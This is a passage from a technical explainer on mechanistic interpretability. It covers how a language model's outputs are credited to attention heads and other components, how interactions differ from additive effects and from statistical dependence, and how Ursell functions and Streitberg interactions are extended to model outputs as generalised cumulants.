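# Separating interactions from additive effects when attributing a language model's behaviour to its parts

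## How a model's output is credited to its parts, and what counts as an interaction

A language model takes a text, split into words or pieces of words (tokens), and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A fixed formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. Attribution is the attempt to work out how much each internal part of the model contributed to an output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines component attribution as the search for one score per component. A component is any part that a researcher can alter separately, such as an attention head, a neuron, or a feature (a direction in the model's activations that an auxiliary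 network has learned to pick out).

One score per component fully describes a model's output only if the output is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on a single component. Outputs often aren't additive. For example, if one word of a long French sentence is replaced with an English one, a program that identifies languages will still classify the sentence as French. Each word therefore gets a score near zero, although the words together determine the answer. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give this example in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* and warn that leaving interactions unmeasured in effect assumes they are zero.

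### The residual stream, and where the adding stops

The assumption comes from the fact that transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, do contain a large sum. At each token position the model holds a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector that stands for the token), and each layer adds its output to the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers have studied more than most, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP layer. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, called the attention pattern, and adds a mix of their contents, weighted by that pattern, to the stream at the current token. An MLP layer works on each position separately, using neurons with a nonlinear response.

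Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the heads of one layer can be treated as independent, each adding its own term. At the last layer the stream is therefore

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l,i} h_{l,i} + \sum_l m_l,$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding, $h_{l,i}$ the output of head $i$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ the output of that layer's MLP. A linear map, the unembedding, then turns the stream into logits. If that were all, each logit would split exactly into one term per component, and a researcher could read off the shares by applying the unembedding to each output in turn. This technique is direct logit attribution.

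GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to the residual stream before the unembedding and before every attention and MLP layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Every component's contribution is therefore divided by a number that depends on all the others, so if one head's output grows very large, the same output from another head has less effect. The usual workaround is to record the divisor on the unaltered run and treat it as a constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For each head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 text sequences, they compared the constant-divisor estimate with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and recomputed the normalisation. The two differed on average by 49% of the typical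 size of the effect. When they fine-tuned the model to work without LayerNorm, the gap fell to zero.

Those figures cover only a head's direct effect on the logits. Components also affect the output through later components, which take the residual stream as their input, and attention and the MLPs make these indirect effects non-additive too. An attention pattern is the softmax of products between a vector computed at one position (the query) and vectors computed at others (the keys), so the model multiplies what one earlier head added at one position by what another added at a different position. A neuron may barely activate for either of two inputs alone but activate strongly for both together. Removing LayerNorm does not remove these interactions. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate linearly the effect of replacing an activation. On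 480 prompts, its errors were about as large in the model without LayerNorm as in an ordinary one, and they attributed the remaining error to the other nonlinearities.

### Measuring what a component does

Experiments on components commonly measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it because it lies close to the sum in the residual stream, so a head can add 1 to the logit difference more or less regardless of what the other heads do. In their example, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. They also say that most patching effects add up in logits, though they base this on practical experience rather than measurement.

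Ablating a component means replacing its output, for example with zero, and seeing what changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace zero ablation of heads to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one by one and found that most contributed little. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on a component's usual output as a kind of constant. Mean ablation therefore substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation substitutes its output on another actual input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument for resampling, which is that zeros and averages both push the model too far from activations that could really occur.

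The general procedure is activation patching, which runs the model on one input while replacing a component's activation with its activation from a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. If copying an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run shifts the logits from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Patching does not pick out components that represent only that the text is English, or that it states a location, because both prompts share those properties.

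The direction of patching also determines what is tested. Noising copies activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to test whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

### Two heads, worked through

Suppose the logit difference is 4 when heads A and B are both intact and 0 when both are ablated. It can still take different values when only one is ablated. The numbers below are invented.

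| | AND-like | OR-like | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads intact | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only A intact | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Only B intact | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Neither intact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from ablating A alone | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Loss from ablating B alone | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two single losses | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Loss from ablating both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the AND-like case each head gets credit for the whole 4 and the scores add up to twice what there is to explain. In the OR-like case both heads get nothing, and a researcher going by single ablations would throw out the only two heads that matter. Write $Y_{AB}$, $Y_A$, $Y_B$ and $Y_\varnothing$ for the first four rows of a column. The sum of the single losses exceeds the joint loss by

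$$I = Y_{AB} - Y_A - Y_B + Y_\varnothing,$$

which is 4 for the AND-like pair, −4 for the OR-like pair and 0 for the additive one.

Starting with both heads ablated and restoring one at a time reverses the errors. Restoring either head alone gains nothing in the AND-like case and the full 4 in the OR-like case, so the AND-like pair is now under-counted and the OR-like pair over-counted. Heimersheim and Nanda note that, in practice, a noising search finds both inputs of an AND and misses those of an OR, while a denoising search does the opposite.

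GPT-2 small contains approximate versions of all three patterns. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched its connections by noising and by denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. Then they removed one or two connections leading into the same component and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. For AND connections, removing two had about the same effect as removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, and for ADDER connections the second removal added substantially to the effect of the first. The OR result follows partly from the labelling, since the noising search would rarely have missed a connection whose removal had a large effect. ADDER connections also contributed far more to the output than AND or OR connections,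 which gives some support to using additive scores.

To check a set of heads for interactions with little compute, MacLeod and colleagues propose ablating the heads one at a time, then all together, and comparing the sum of the single effects with the joint effect. A mismatch proves that there is some interaction but doesn't show which heads are involved. A match is weaker evidence that there is none, because positive and negative interactions can cancel within a larger set of heads, or across prompts when a researcher averages over them.

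### Two things called "interaction"

So far, "interaction" has referred to how the output responds when someone changes the components. The word is also used for components whose activations vary together across inputs. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) separates the two meanings. In the paper's terms, variables are dependent if they are statistically related, whatever the model computes from them, while a function is an interaction if it can't be written as a sum of one-variable functions, regardless of how its inputs are distributed. The paper is about the input variables of a predictive model, but the distinction applies directly to heads.

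Statistical dependence and interaction can each occur without the other. Suppose that heads A and B each output 1 on half of all prompts and 0 on the rest, always on the same prompts, and that the logit difference is $A + B$. The activations are perfectly correlated, with covariance 1/4. But the heads do not interact, because on a prompt where both are active, setting either head alone to zero lowers the logit difference by 1, and setting both to zero lowers it by 2, the sum of the separate effects.

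Now suppose each head still outputs 1 on half the prompts, but independently of the other, and the logit difference is $A \times B$. The covariance of the two activations is zero. On a prompt where both heads are active, removing either one lowers the logit difference by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, so $I = 1$. Recording the two activations would not reveal this interaction, however many prompts were recorded.

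Interactions and correlations between components can mask each other. König and colleagues take $Y = X_1 + X_2 + cX_1X_2$, where the two variables are normally distributed with variance 1. With $c = 0$ and no correlation, each variable alone explains half the variance of $Y$ and the two together explain all of it. The same is true with $c = \sqrt{6}$ and a correlation of 0.5. The product term makes the pair explain more than the sum of what each variable explains alone, the correlation makes it explain less, and at these values the two effects cancel. A method based only on how well the components predict the output therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

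The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse statistical dependence with interaction. The Ursell function, or joint cumulant, is a combination of averages that is zero whenever the variables split into independent groups. A nonzero value for a set of activations therefore indicates dependence among them, yet *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) calls the resulting terms "irreducible interactions".

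### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Most of the evidence on interactions between heads comes from one small task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates and ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 of them. The right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases.

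They then looked for the circuit, the set of components that produces the behaviour. They first patched each head's direct path to the logits, kept the heads that mattered, and repeated the step to find which earlier heads influenced those. They ablated components by replacing their activations with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve the grammar but remove the repeated name. The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven groups.

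| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 4 | Supply the same signal by another route, using the output of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, pass on the signal and steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
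| Name mover | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying of "Mary" when the name movers are ablated |

(The "S" in S-inhibition stands for "subject".)

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues fed names directly to these heads, the same name was among the top five resulting logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. There is less evidence for the roles of the duplicate-token and induction heads, and the paper lists checks that its authors did not have time to run.

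Both patterns from the two-head example appear here. The S-inhibition heads and the repetition signal they pass on are each of little use without the other, so the chain is AND-like. The name movers and their backups look more like an OR, because the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. This is a case of self-repair, in which later components change their output after an ablation and restore part of what was lost. Chen and colleagues found a similar division when they matched their connections to these groups. Their OR connections into a component came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, while their AND connections typically came from heads with different functions.

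The circuit is a hand-made map of a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, and it remains in use because so few maps like it exist. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task partly because of the existing literature on its mechanism. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), who measured interactions among the circuit's heads in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. It is still only an approximation. The 26 heads keep 87% of the logit difference when every other head is ablated. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave differently, the worst sets left the two up to 3.09 apart, which is most of the original logit difference of 3.56.

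## The Ursell function and the property that defines it

The molecules of an ideal gas exert no forces on one another, so knowing where one of them is gives no information about the rest. In a real gas, molecules that come close attract or repel each other, so the probability of an arrangement is not a product of one factor per molecule. Harold Ursell's 1927 paper *The evaluation of Gibbs' phase-integral for imperfect gases* broke the statistics of such a gas into contributions from clusters of molecules.

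Statistical mechanics gives every arrangement a weight $e^{-\beta V}$, where $V$ is the energy due to the forces between the molecules and $\beta$ is larger when the gas is colder. Write $W_{12}$ for the weight of molecules 1 and 2 taken on their own, and $W_{123}$ for the weight of all three. A single molecule has weight 1, and so does a pair too far apart for any force to act. *Surface in statistical ensembles* (2010) writes out the first of Ursell's functions as

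$$u_1 = 1, \qquad u_{12} = W_{12} - 1, \qquad u_{123} = W_{123} - W_{12} - W_{13} - W_{23} + 2.$$

If molecule 3 is far away from the other two, $W_{13}$ and $W_{23}$ become 1, $W_{123}$ becomes equal to $W_{12}$, and $u_{123}$ becomes $W_{12} - W_{12} - 1 - 1 + 2 = 0$. The same happens if molecule 1 or molecule 2 moves away instead. With more molecules, the function also goes to zero when a whole group moves away together, so a nonzero value indicates a cluster. Physicists expand the pressure of a gas as a series built from these functions, in which each successive term involves larger clusters.

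The construction doesn't depend on gases. For random variables, the average of a product takes the place of the weight of a group, and the result is what statisticians call the joint cumulant and physicists the connected correlation function. For a language model the variables could be the activations of several heads, with averages taken over prompts. (Putting the model's output where the product stands is a further step, and the Ursell function in its original form does not involve the output at all.)

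### Orders two, three and four

The definition starts from a rule for taking joint averages apart. Write $E$ for an average and $u$ for the Ursell function. For two and three variables the rule reads

$$E[XY] = u(X,Y) + u(X)\,u(Y),$$

$$E[XYZ] = u(X,Y,Z) + u(X,Y)\,u(Z) + u(X,Z)\,u(Y) + u(Y,Z)\,u(X) + u(X)\,u(Y)\,u(Z).$$

The right-hand side has one term for every partition of the variables, that is, for every way of dividing them into non-empty blocks so that each variable belongs to exactly one block. In general,

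$$E[X_1 \cdots X_n] = \sum_{\pi} \prod_{B \in \pi} u(X_B),$$

where $\pi$ runs over the partitions and $u(X_B)$ is the Ursell function of the variables in block $B$. For a single variable, $u(X)$ is just its average. Each equation brings in one new unknown, so they can be solved in turn:

$$u(X,Y) = E[XY] - E[X]E[Y],$$

$$u(X,Y,Z) = E[XYZ] - E[XY]E[Z] - E[XZ]E[Y] - E[YZ]E[X] + 2E[X]E[Y]E[Z].$$

The second-order function is the ordinary covariance. The third-order function has the same coefficients as Ursell's $u_{123}$, which omits the single-molecule weights because they all equal 1.

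Malacan (2025), in *Ursell functions in lattice gauge theory*, takes the general solution as the definition:

$$u(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \sum_{\pi} (-1)^{k-1}(k-1)! \prod_{B \in \pi} E\Big[\prod_{i \in B} X_i\Big],$$

where $k$ is the number of blocks in $\pi$. The odd-looking coefficient comes from a logarithm. Let $M = E[\exp(z_1X_1 + \dots + z_nX_n)]$, a function of auxiliary numbers $z_1,\dots,z_n$. Its series expansion contains the joint averages, with $E[X_1X_2]$ multiplying $z_1z_2$ and so on. The Ursell function is the coefficient of $z_1z_2\cdots z_n$ in $\log M$. To find it, expand

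$$\log M = (M-1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(M-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}(M-1)^3 - \dots$$

The $k$-th power produces products of $k$ averages. A partition into $k$ blocks appears $k!$ times, once for each order of its blocks, and the series multiplies each appearance by $(-1)^{k-1}/k$, so the partition's coefficient is $(-1)^{k-1}(k-1)!$. *On stable pair potentials with an attractive tail* (2015) reaches the same coefficient for gases by Möbius inversion, a general method for undoing sums over ordered collections such as the partitions of a set.

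At order four there are 15 partitions.

| Block sizes | Example of a term | Number of terms | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $E[XYZW]$ | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | $E[XYZ]E[W]$ | 4 | −1 |
| 2 and 2 | $E[XY]E[ZW]$ | 3 | −1 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | $E[XY]E[Z]E[W]$ | 6 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | $E[X]E[Y]E[Z]E[W]$ | 1 | −6 |

The number of partitions grows quickly, to 52 for five variables and 115,975 for ten. Some of the work disappears if the averages are subtracted first, which leaves every Ursell function from order two upwards unchanged. Any partition with a variable alone in its block then contributes zero. With lower-case letters for the deviations from the average, the second- and third-order functions shrink to $E[xy]$ and $E[xyz]$, and the fourth-order one to

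$$E[xyzw] - E[xy]E[zw] - E[xz]E[yw] - E[xw]E[yz].$$

### Why it vanishes when the variables split

Suppose $X$ is independent of the pair $(Y,Z)$, while $Y$ and $Z$ may depend on each other in any way. Independence means that averages factorise: $E[XYZ] = E[X]E[YZ]$, $E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]$ and $E[XZ] = E[X]E[Z]$. Put these into the third-order formula:

$$u(X,Y,Z) = E[X]E[YZ] - E[X]E[Y]E[Z] - E[X]E[Z]E[Y] - E[YZ]E[X] + 2E[X]E[Y]E[Z].$$

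The first and fourth terms cancel, and so do the other three. The formula is symmetric in the three variables, so it is also zero when $Y$ or $Z$ is the independent one.

The logarithm gives a short proof for any number of variables. If the variables fall into two groups that are independent of each other, $M$ is the product of one factor for each group, so $\log M$ is the sum of two terms. Each term contains $z$'s from only one group, so the coefficient of $z_1z_2\cdots z_n$ in $\log M$ is zero.

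The third-order Ursell function is useful because it is zero whenever one of three heads is independent of the other two, even if those two are correlated. A nonzero value therefore means that none of the three heads is independent of the other two. A test for joint independence would flag the three heads if any two of them were correlated.

### How much the vanishing property fixes

In 1975 Percus proved that, up to a constant factor, the Ursell function is the only multilinear quantity that vanishes in these circumstances. Multilinear means linear in each variable separately: doubling one variable doubles the value, and replacing a variable with a sum of two gives the sum of the two values. The square of the Ursell function, for example, also vanishes in these circumstances but is not multilinear.

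For three variables it takes a few lines to see why there is no freedom left among combinations of joint averages. Such a combination has the form

$$a\,E[XYZ] + b_1E[X]E[YZ] + b_2E[Y]E[XZ] + b_3E[Z]E[XY] + c\,E[X]E[Y]E[Z].$$

If $X$ is independent of $(Y,Z)$, the expression reduces to $(a+b_1)E[X]E[YZ] + (b_2+b_3+c)E[X]E[Y]E[Z]$. This must be zero whatever the averages are, so $b_1 = -a$ and $b_2 + b_3 + c = 0$. Letting $Y$ and then $Z$ be the independent variable gives $b_2 = b_3 = -a$, and hence $c = 2a$. Only the overall factor $a$ is undetermined.

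An average of products is a single number, and a lot can happen in a joint distribution without moving it. The statistician Bernd Streitberg proved a version of the result for whole distributions. Streitberg (1999), in *Exploring Interactions in High-Dimensional Tables*, a paper that friends found among his files and published after his death, states it for variables with finitely many values. Their joint distribution $P$ is then a table with one probability for each combination of values. For each partition $\pi$, let $P_\pi$ be the table obtained by multiplying the distributions of the separate blocks, which is the table that would hold if the blocks were independent. Streitberg asks for an interaction table $\Delta$ that meets three conditions:

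1. $\Delta$ is a linear combination of the tables $P_\pi$.
2. In this combination the original table $P$ has coefficient 1.
3. If $P$ equals any $P_\pi$ with two or more blocks, every entry of $\Delta$ is zero.

Exactly one $\Delta$ meets them, and its coefficients are again $(-1)^{k-1}(k-1)!$. For three variables,

$$\Delta = P_{123} - P_1P_{23} - P_2P_{13} - P_3P_{12} + 2P_1P_2P_3.$$

In *On Symmetric Partition Lattices and Probability Interactions*, Guella (2026) also lists the requirement that relabelling the variables makes no difference, but Streitberg's three conditions determine the coefficients without it.

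The theorem depends heavily on the condition that $\Delta$ be linear in the tables $P_\pi$. This condition excludes measures built from logarithms of probabilities, which have a different kind of vanishing property. The theorem therefore identifies the only linear measure that is zero for independent groups, but other measures of interaction may also be reasonable.

Streitberg shows that each entry of the interaction table $\Delta$ is the Ursell function of a set of yes/no variables, one for each original variable. Each yes/no variable is 1 if its original variable has the value belonging to that entry's cell and 0 otherwise. Rodríguez and Bárdossy, in *Modeling of Multivariate Interactions Through Their Manifestations and Low Dimensional Model Building*, point out that the Ursell function of the original variables is, up to sign, the integral of the Streitberg interaction written with cumulative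 distribution functions. The Ursell function thus condenses the table into one number, which can be zero even when the table is not, because positive and negative parts of the table can cancel.

### Lancaster's simpler measure and the fourth variable

Streitberg was repairing an older proposal. In 1969 H. O. Lancaster had defined an interaction by a formal product,

$$\Delta_L = (P_1^* - P_1)(P_2^* - P_2)\cdots(P_n^* - P_n),$$

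with the rule that starred factors merge when the product is multiplied out, so that $P_1^*P_2^*$ means the joint distribution $P_{12}$. For two variables this gives $P_{12} - P_1P_2$. For three it gives the same five terms as Streitberg's formula. The counterpart for averages is the central moment, the average of the product of the deviations, which equals the Ursell function at orders two and three.

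With four variables the two part ways. Toss a fair coin and record the result twice, as $X_1$ and $X_2$, with heads as 1 and tails as −1. Toss another coin and record it twice as $X_3$ and $X_4$. The two tosses have no connection, so a measure of four-way interaction ought to be zero. All four averages are zero, so the central moment is

$$E[X_1X_2X_3X_4] = E[X_1X_2]\,E[X_3X_4] = 1 \times 1 = 1.$$

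The fourth-order Ursell function subtracts the three products of pairs. The first is $E[X_1X_2]E[X_3X_4] = 1$ and the other two are zero, which leaves $1 - 1 = 0$.

*Lancaster Interactions Revisited* (Streitberg, 1990) pointed out that with four or more variables, Lancaster's interaction need not vanish when the variables consist of two independent groups. For two independent pairs, it equals the product of their pairwise interactions. This happens because each term in the expansion of Lancaster's product merges all its starred factors into one block and leaves every other variable on its own. For four variables, the expansion therefore uses only 12 of the 15 partitions, omitting the three that have two blocks of two.

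Lancaster's measure is still useful. Liu, Peach and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction Measures, Partition Lattices and Kernel Tests for High-Order Interactions*, prove that it is zero whenever at least one variable is independent of all the others together. A nonzero value for four heads would therefore show that no single head is independent of the other three, but the heads could still form two pairs that are independent of each other. The measure also takes much less computation to estimate than the Streitberg interaction, because after centring it needs one product per pair of samples instead of a sum over partitions.

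Liu and colleagues also turn both measures into statistical tests. Their test for a four-way Streitberg interaction checks each of the seven ways of splitting four variables into two groups. For each split, it shuffles the smaller group's observations across samples and keeps the larger group's in place, which destroys any dependence between the groups. It repeats this many times, recomputing the interaction after each shuffle, to estimate how large a value chance alone would produce. The test reports an interaction only if the measured value is too large to attribute to chance under all seven splits.

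### A three-way dependence with nothing in the pairs

The standard example of what the third-order function can detect uses two coins. Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent fair coins with values 1 and −1, and let $Z = XY$. There are four equally likely outcomes:

| $X$ | $Y$ | $Z = XY$ | $XYZ$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Each variable averages zero, and so does each product of two, since $XZ = X^2Y = Y$ and $YZ = X$. All three pairwise Ursell functions are therefore zero. Any two of the variables are also fully independent, but together they determine the third. The product $XYZ$ is always 1, and every other term in the formula is zero, so $u(X,Y,Z) = 1$. A researcher who recorded three such components and computed only pairwise correlations would not detect this dependence.

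### Zero does not prove independence

The Ursell function is zero if the variables split into independent groups, but it can also be zero when they don't. For example, two variables can be uncorrelated but still dependent. The Streitberg interaction avoids this problem for two variables, though not for three, because $P_{12} - P_1P_2$ is zero everywhere only when the two variables are independent.

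Guella gives a construction that works for any number of variables from three upwards. For three variables with values 1 and −1, it assigns each outcome the probability

$$P(s_1,s_2,s_3) = \tfrac{1}{8}\big[1 + \varepsilon\, s_1(s_2 + s_3)\big], \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

When $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the two outcomes in which all three variables agree have probability 3/16 each, the two in which $s_1$ disagrees with both of the others have probability 1/16 each, and the remaining four have probability 1/8 each. The covariance of $s_1$ with each of the other two variables is 1/4, while $s_2$ and $s_3$ are independent of each other. Every division into two groups separates $s_1$ from a variable it is correlated with, so the distribution does not split.

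To compute the interaction, note that the pair distributions are $P_{12} = \frac14(1+\varepsilon s_1s_2)$, $P_{13} = \frac14(1+\varepsilon s_1s_3)$ and $P_{23} = \frac14$, and that each single variable has probability 1/2 for either value. Streitberg's formula gives

$$\Delta = \tfrac18\big[(1+\varepsilon s_1s_2+\varepsilon s_1s_3) - 1 - (1+\varepsilon s_1s_3) - (1+\varepsilon s_1s_2) + 2\big] = 0$$

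for every outcome. The whole table is zero, and the third-order Ursell function with it. There is a case for saying that zero is the right answer here, since the pairwise covariances account for everything the three variables do together. But anyone who read the zero as evidence that one of the variables was unrelated to the rest would be wrong.

An even simpler case is a single fair coin, with values 1 and −1, recorded three times. The three copies are fully dependent, yet their third-order Ursell function is zero, as is every entry of their Streitberg interaction. With four copies the Ursell function is −2, with six it is 16, and with eight it is −272, although the variables are still perfect copies with the same two values. The size and sign of a high-order value are therefore poor guides to how strongly the variables depend on one another. Streitberg looked for bounds that would turn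 the interactions into something like a correlation coefficient and described the problem as "essentially unsolved". Rodríguez and Bárdossy ask how anyone would interpret a "correlation" of −0.8 among four variables, or picture the data that produced it.

For normally distributed variables, Guella proves that the Streitberg interaction is zero only if the distribution splits. The Ursell function is less informative. The logarithm of $M$ for a normal distribution has no terms beyond the second order, so every Ursell function of three or more normal variables is zero, however strongly they are correlated. Three heads with exactly normal activations would have a third-order Ursell function of zero but could still have a nonzero Streitberg interaction.

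Rodríguez and Bárdossy connect the converse to whether a distribution is determined by its moments, the averages of products of powers of the variables. The three copies of a coin show that this condition is not enough for a single Ursell function, because their moments do determine their distribution. A converse does hold for bounded variables, but it requires computing many more Ursell functions. Two groups are independent if every Ursell function that contains variables from both groups is zero, including those in which a variable appears several times, such as $u(X,X,Y)$. Then $\log M$ has no mixed terms, so $M$ factorises, and so does the distribution.

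### Connected does not mean genuinely three-way

So zero can hide a dependence. A nonzero third-order value is also easy to over-read, and Ursell's own gases supply the counterexample. Suppose that forces act only between pairs of molecules, and write the weight of a pair as $W_{12} = 1 + f_{12}$, where $f_{12}$ is zero if no force acts. The energies of the pairs add up, so their weights multiply:

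$$W_{123} = (1+f_{12})(1+f_{13})(1+f_{23}).$$

Substituting into $u_{123} = W_{123} - W_{12} - W_{13} - W_{23} + 2$ and cancelling leaves

$$u_{123} = f_{12}f_{13} + f_{12}f_{23} + f_{13}f_{23} + f_{12}f_{13}f_{23}.$$

Now let every $f$ equal 1, so an attraction doubles the weight of each pair. The first three terms together contribute 3 and the last contributes 1, so $u_{123} = 4$, even though no force in this gas involves three molecules at once. Direct calculation gives the same value, $8 - 2 - 2 - 2 + 2 = 4$.

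A drawing shows why, with a dot for each molecule and a line between two dots for each factor $f$. The four terms are the four ways to join three dots into one connected figure, three with two lines and one with three. Some physicists start from this picture. *The phase transition of the Marcu-Fredenhagen ratio in the abelian lattice Higgs* (2024) defines its Ursell functions as a sum over connected graphs, for objects that cannot overlap, so $f$ is −1 for a pair in conflict and 0 otherwise. "Connected" means that pairwise links join all the variables, directly or through other variables. Four dots can be joined into 38 connected figures, so with four molecules and every $f$ equal to 1, $u_{1234} = 38$, even though forces act only between pairs.

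A quantity that does register the absence of three-body forces is the three-way term of the logarithm of the weight:

$$\log W_{123} - \log W_{12} - \log W_{13} - \log W_{23} = \log 8 - 3\log 2 = 0.$$

(The terms for single molecules are $\log 1 = 0$ and drop out.) The three-way term is zero for any values of the $f$'s greater than −1, because the logarithm turns the product of pair factors into a sum. The Ursell function also comes from a logarithm, so the two are easy to confuse. The three-way term uses the logarithm of each group's weight separately, whereas the Ursell function comes from the logarithm of a generating function, which first adds up the contributions of all groups of molecules.

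Models of magnets give a similar result, with real averages in place of weights. The Ising model is a grid of spins, each 1 or −1, whose energy contains only terms for pairs. By symmetry, its odd-order Ursell functions are zero. Shlosman proved that the even-order ones alternate in sign, positive at order two, negative at order four and so on, wherever the spins are on the grid. Malacan studied Ising lattice gauge theory, a related model where the spins sit on the edges of the grid and each energy term involves the four edges of a square. There the second-order function of the edge spins is always zero, and the fourth-order one is positive for some sets of edges. A nonzero fourth-order value is therefore not enough to tell whether a system's energy has only pair terms or only four-way terms.

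Components of a language model could mislead in the same way. For example, three heads might all copy one signal from an earlier layer, each outputting 1 when the signal is present and 0 when it is not. The third-order Ursell function of their outputs is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.072$ if the signal is present on 10% of prompts, zero if it is present on 50%, and −0.072 if it is present on 90%. The wiring is the same in all three cases, and only the mix of prompts differs.

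It might seem that a researcher should simply work with logarithms. Statisticians have a long tradition of doing so: they call an interaction multiplicative if it is defined through logarithms of probabilities and additive if it is defined, as Lancaster's and Streitberg's are, through differences of probabilities. Darroch and Speed (1983), in *Additive and Multiplicative Models and Interactions*, treat the two in a single framework, in which each kind of model is the simplest one compatible with a given set of marginal distributions. (A parallel choice arises for a model's output, which can be read as logits or as probabilities.)

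Streitberg had practical objections to multiplicative interactions. Whether given variables interact multiplicatively generally depends on which other variables are in the table, and merging two categories of one variable can create a new interaction. Large tables are also likely to have many empty cells, which makes the usual approximations for tests and confidence intervals unreliable. The additive interaction of three variables, however, depends only on their joint distribution. This is an advantage when studying a network with far more components than anyone records at once, because the Ursell function of three heads' activations stays the same whatever other heads the researcher includes.

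## Extending the Ursell function to arbitrary model outputs

The Ursell function of three heads' activations does not depend on what the model later does with those activations, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to explain the model's output. MacLeod and colleagues remove this limitation by replacing the product of the variables with an arbitrary function $f$, such as the logit difference. They call the resulting quantities generalised cumulants.

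### Two components

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activations of two heads, which vary from prompt to prompt, and let $f(x,y)$ be the model's output when the first head has activation $x$ and the second has activation $y$. The covariance $E[XY] - E[X]E[Y]$ compares two averages of the product $xy$. In the first, $x$ and $y$ come from the same prompt. In the second, they come from two prompts drawn separately. Putting $f$ in place of the product gives

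$$K_f(X,Y) = E_{XY}[f] - E_{X|Y}[f],$$

where variables written together come from one prompt and a bar separates variables that come from different prompts. MacLeod and colleagues call this the generalised covariance.

A researcher can measure both terms, which are averages, by activation patching. For the first, the researcher draws a prompt, records both heads' activations on it, patches both into the model and notes the output. For the second, the researcher draws two prompts and patches in one head's activation from each. Over many repetitions, each head takes the same values equally often in both experiments, so the experiments differ only in how the activations are paired. $K_f(X,Y)$ is therefore the part of the average output that depends on which activations occur together.

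The definition does not specify which prompt the rest of the model runs on. A researcher can keep the rest on one fixed reference prompt or treat it as a third variable with its own prompt. In the second case, using the same prompt for all three variables is the same as running the model unaltered.

Unlike a covariance, which doubles when one of its variables is doubled, $K_f$ need not double when a head's activation is doubled, because the model may respond nonlinearly. $K_f$ is still linear in $f$, so its value for the logit difference is its value for the right answer's logit minus its value for the wrong answer's.

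### Three components or more

For three variables the average output again splits into one term per partition:

$$E_{XYZ}[f] = K_f(X|Y|Z) + K_f(X,Y|Z) + K_f(X,Z|Y) + K_f(Y,Z|X) + K_f(X,Y,Z).$$

In the original rule each term was a product of Ursell functions, one for each block. With a general $f$ there is nothing to multiply, so MacLeod and colleagues deal with the blocks in turn. They compute the term for one block while treating the remaining variables as fixed. The result is a function of those remaining variables, to which they apply the same procedure with the next block. The order of the blocks makes no difference. For a single variable the procedure is simply averaging, so

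$$K_f(X|Y|Z) = E_{X|Y|Z}[f], \qquad K_f(X,Y|Z) = E_{XY|Z}[f] - E_{X|Y|Z}[f],$$

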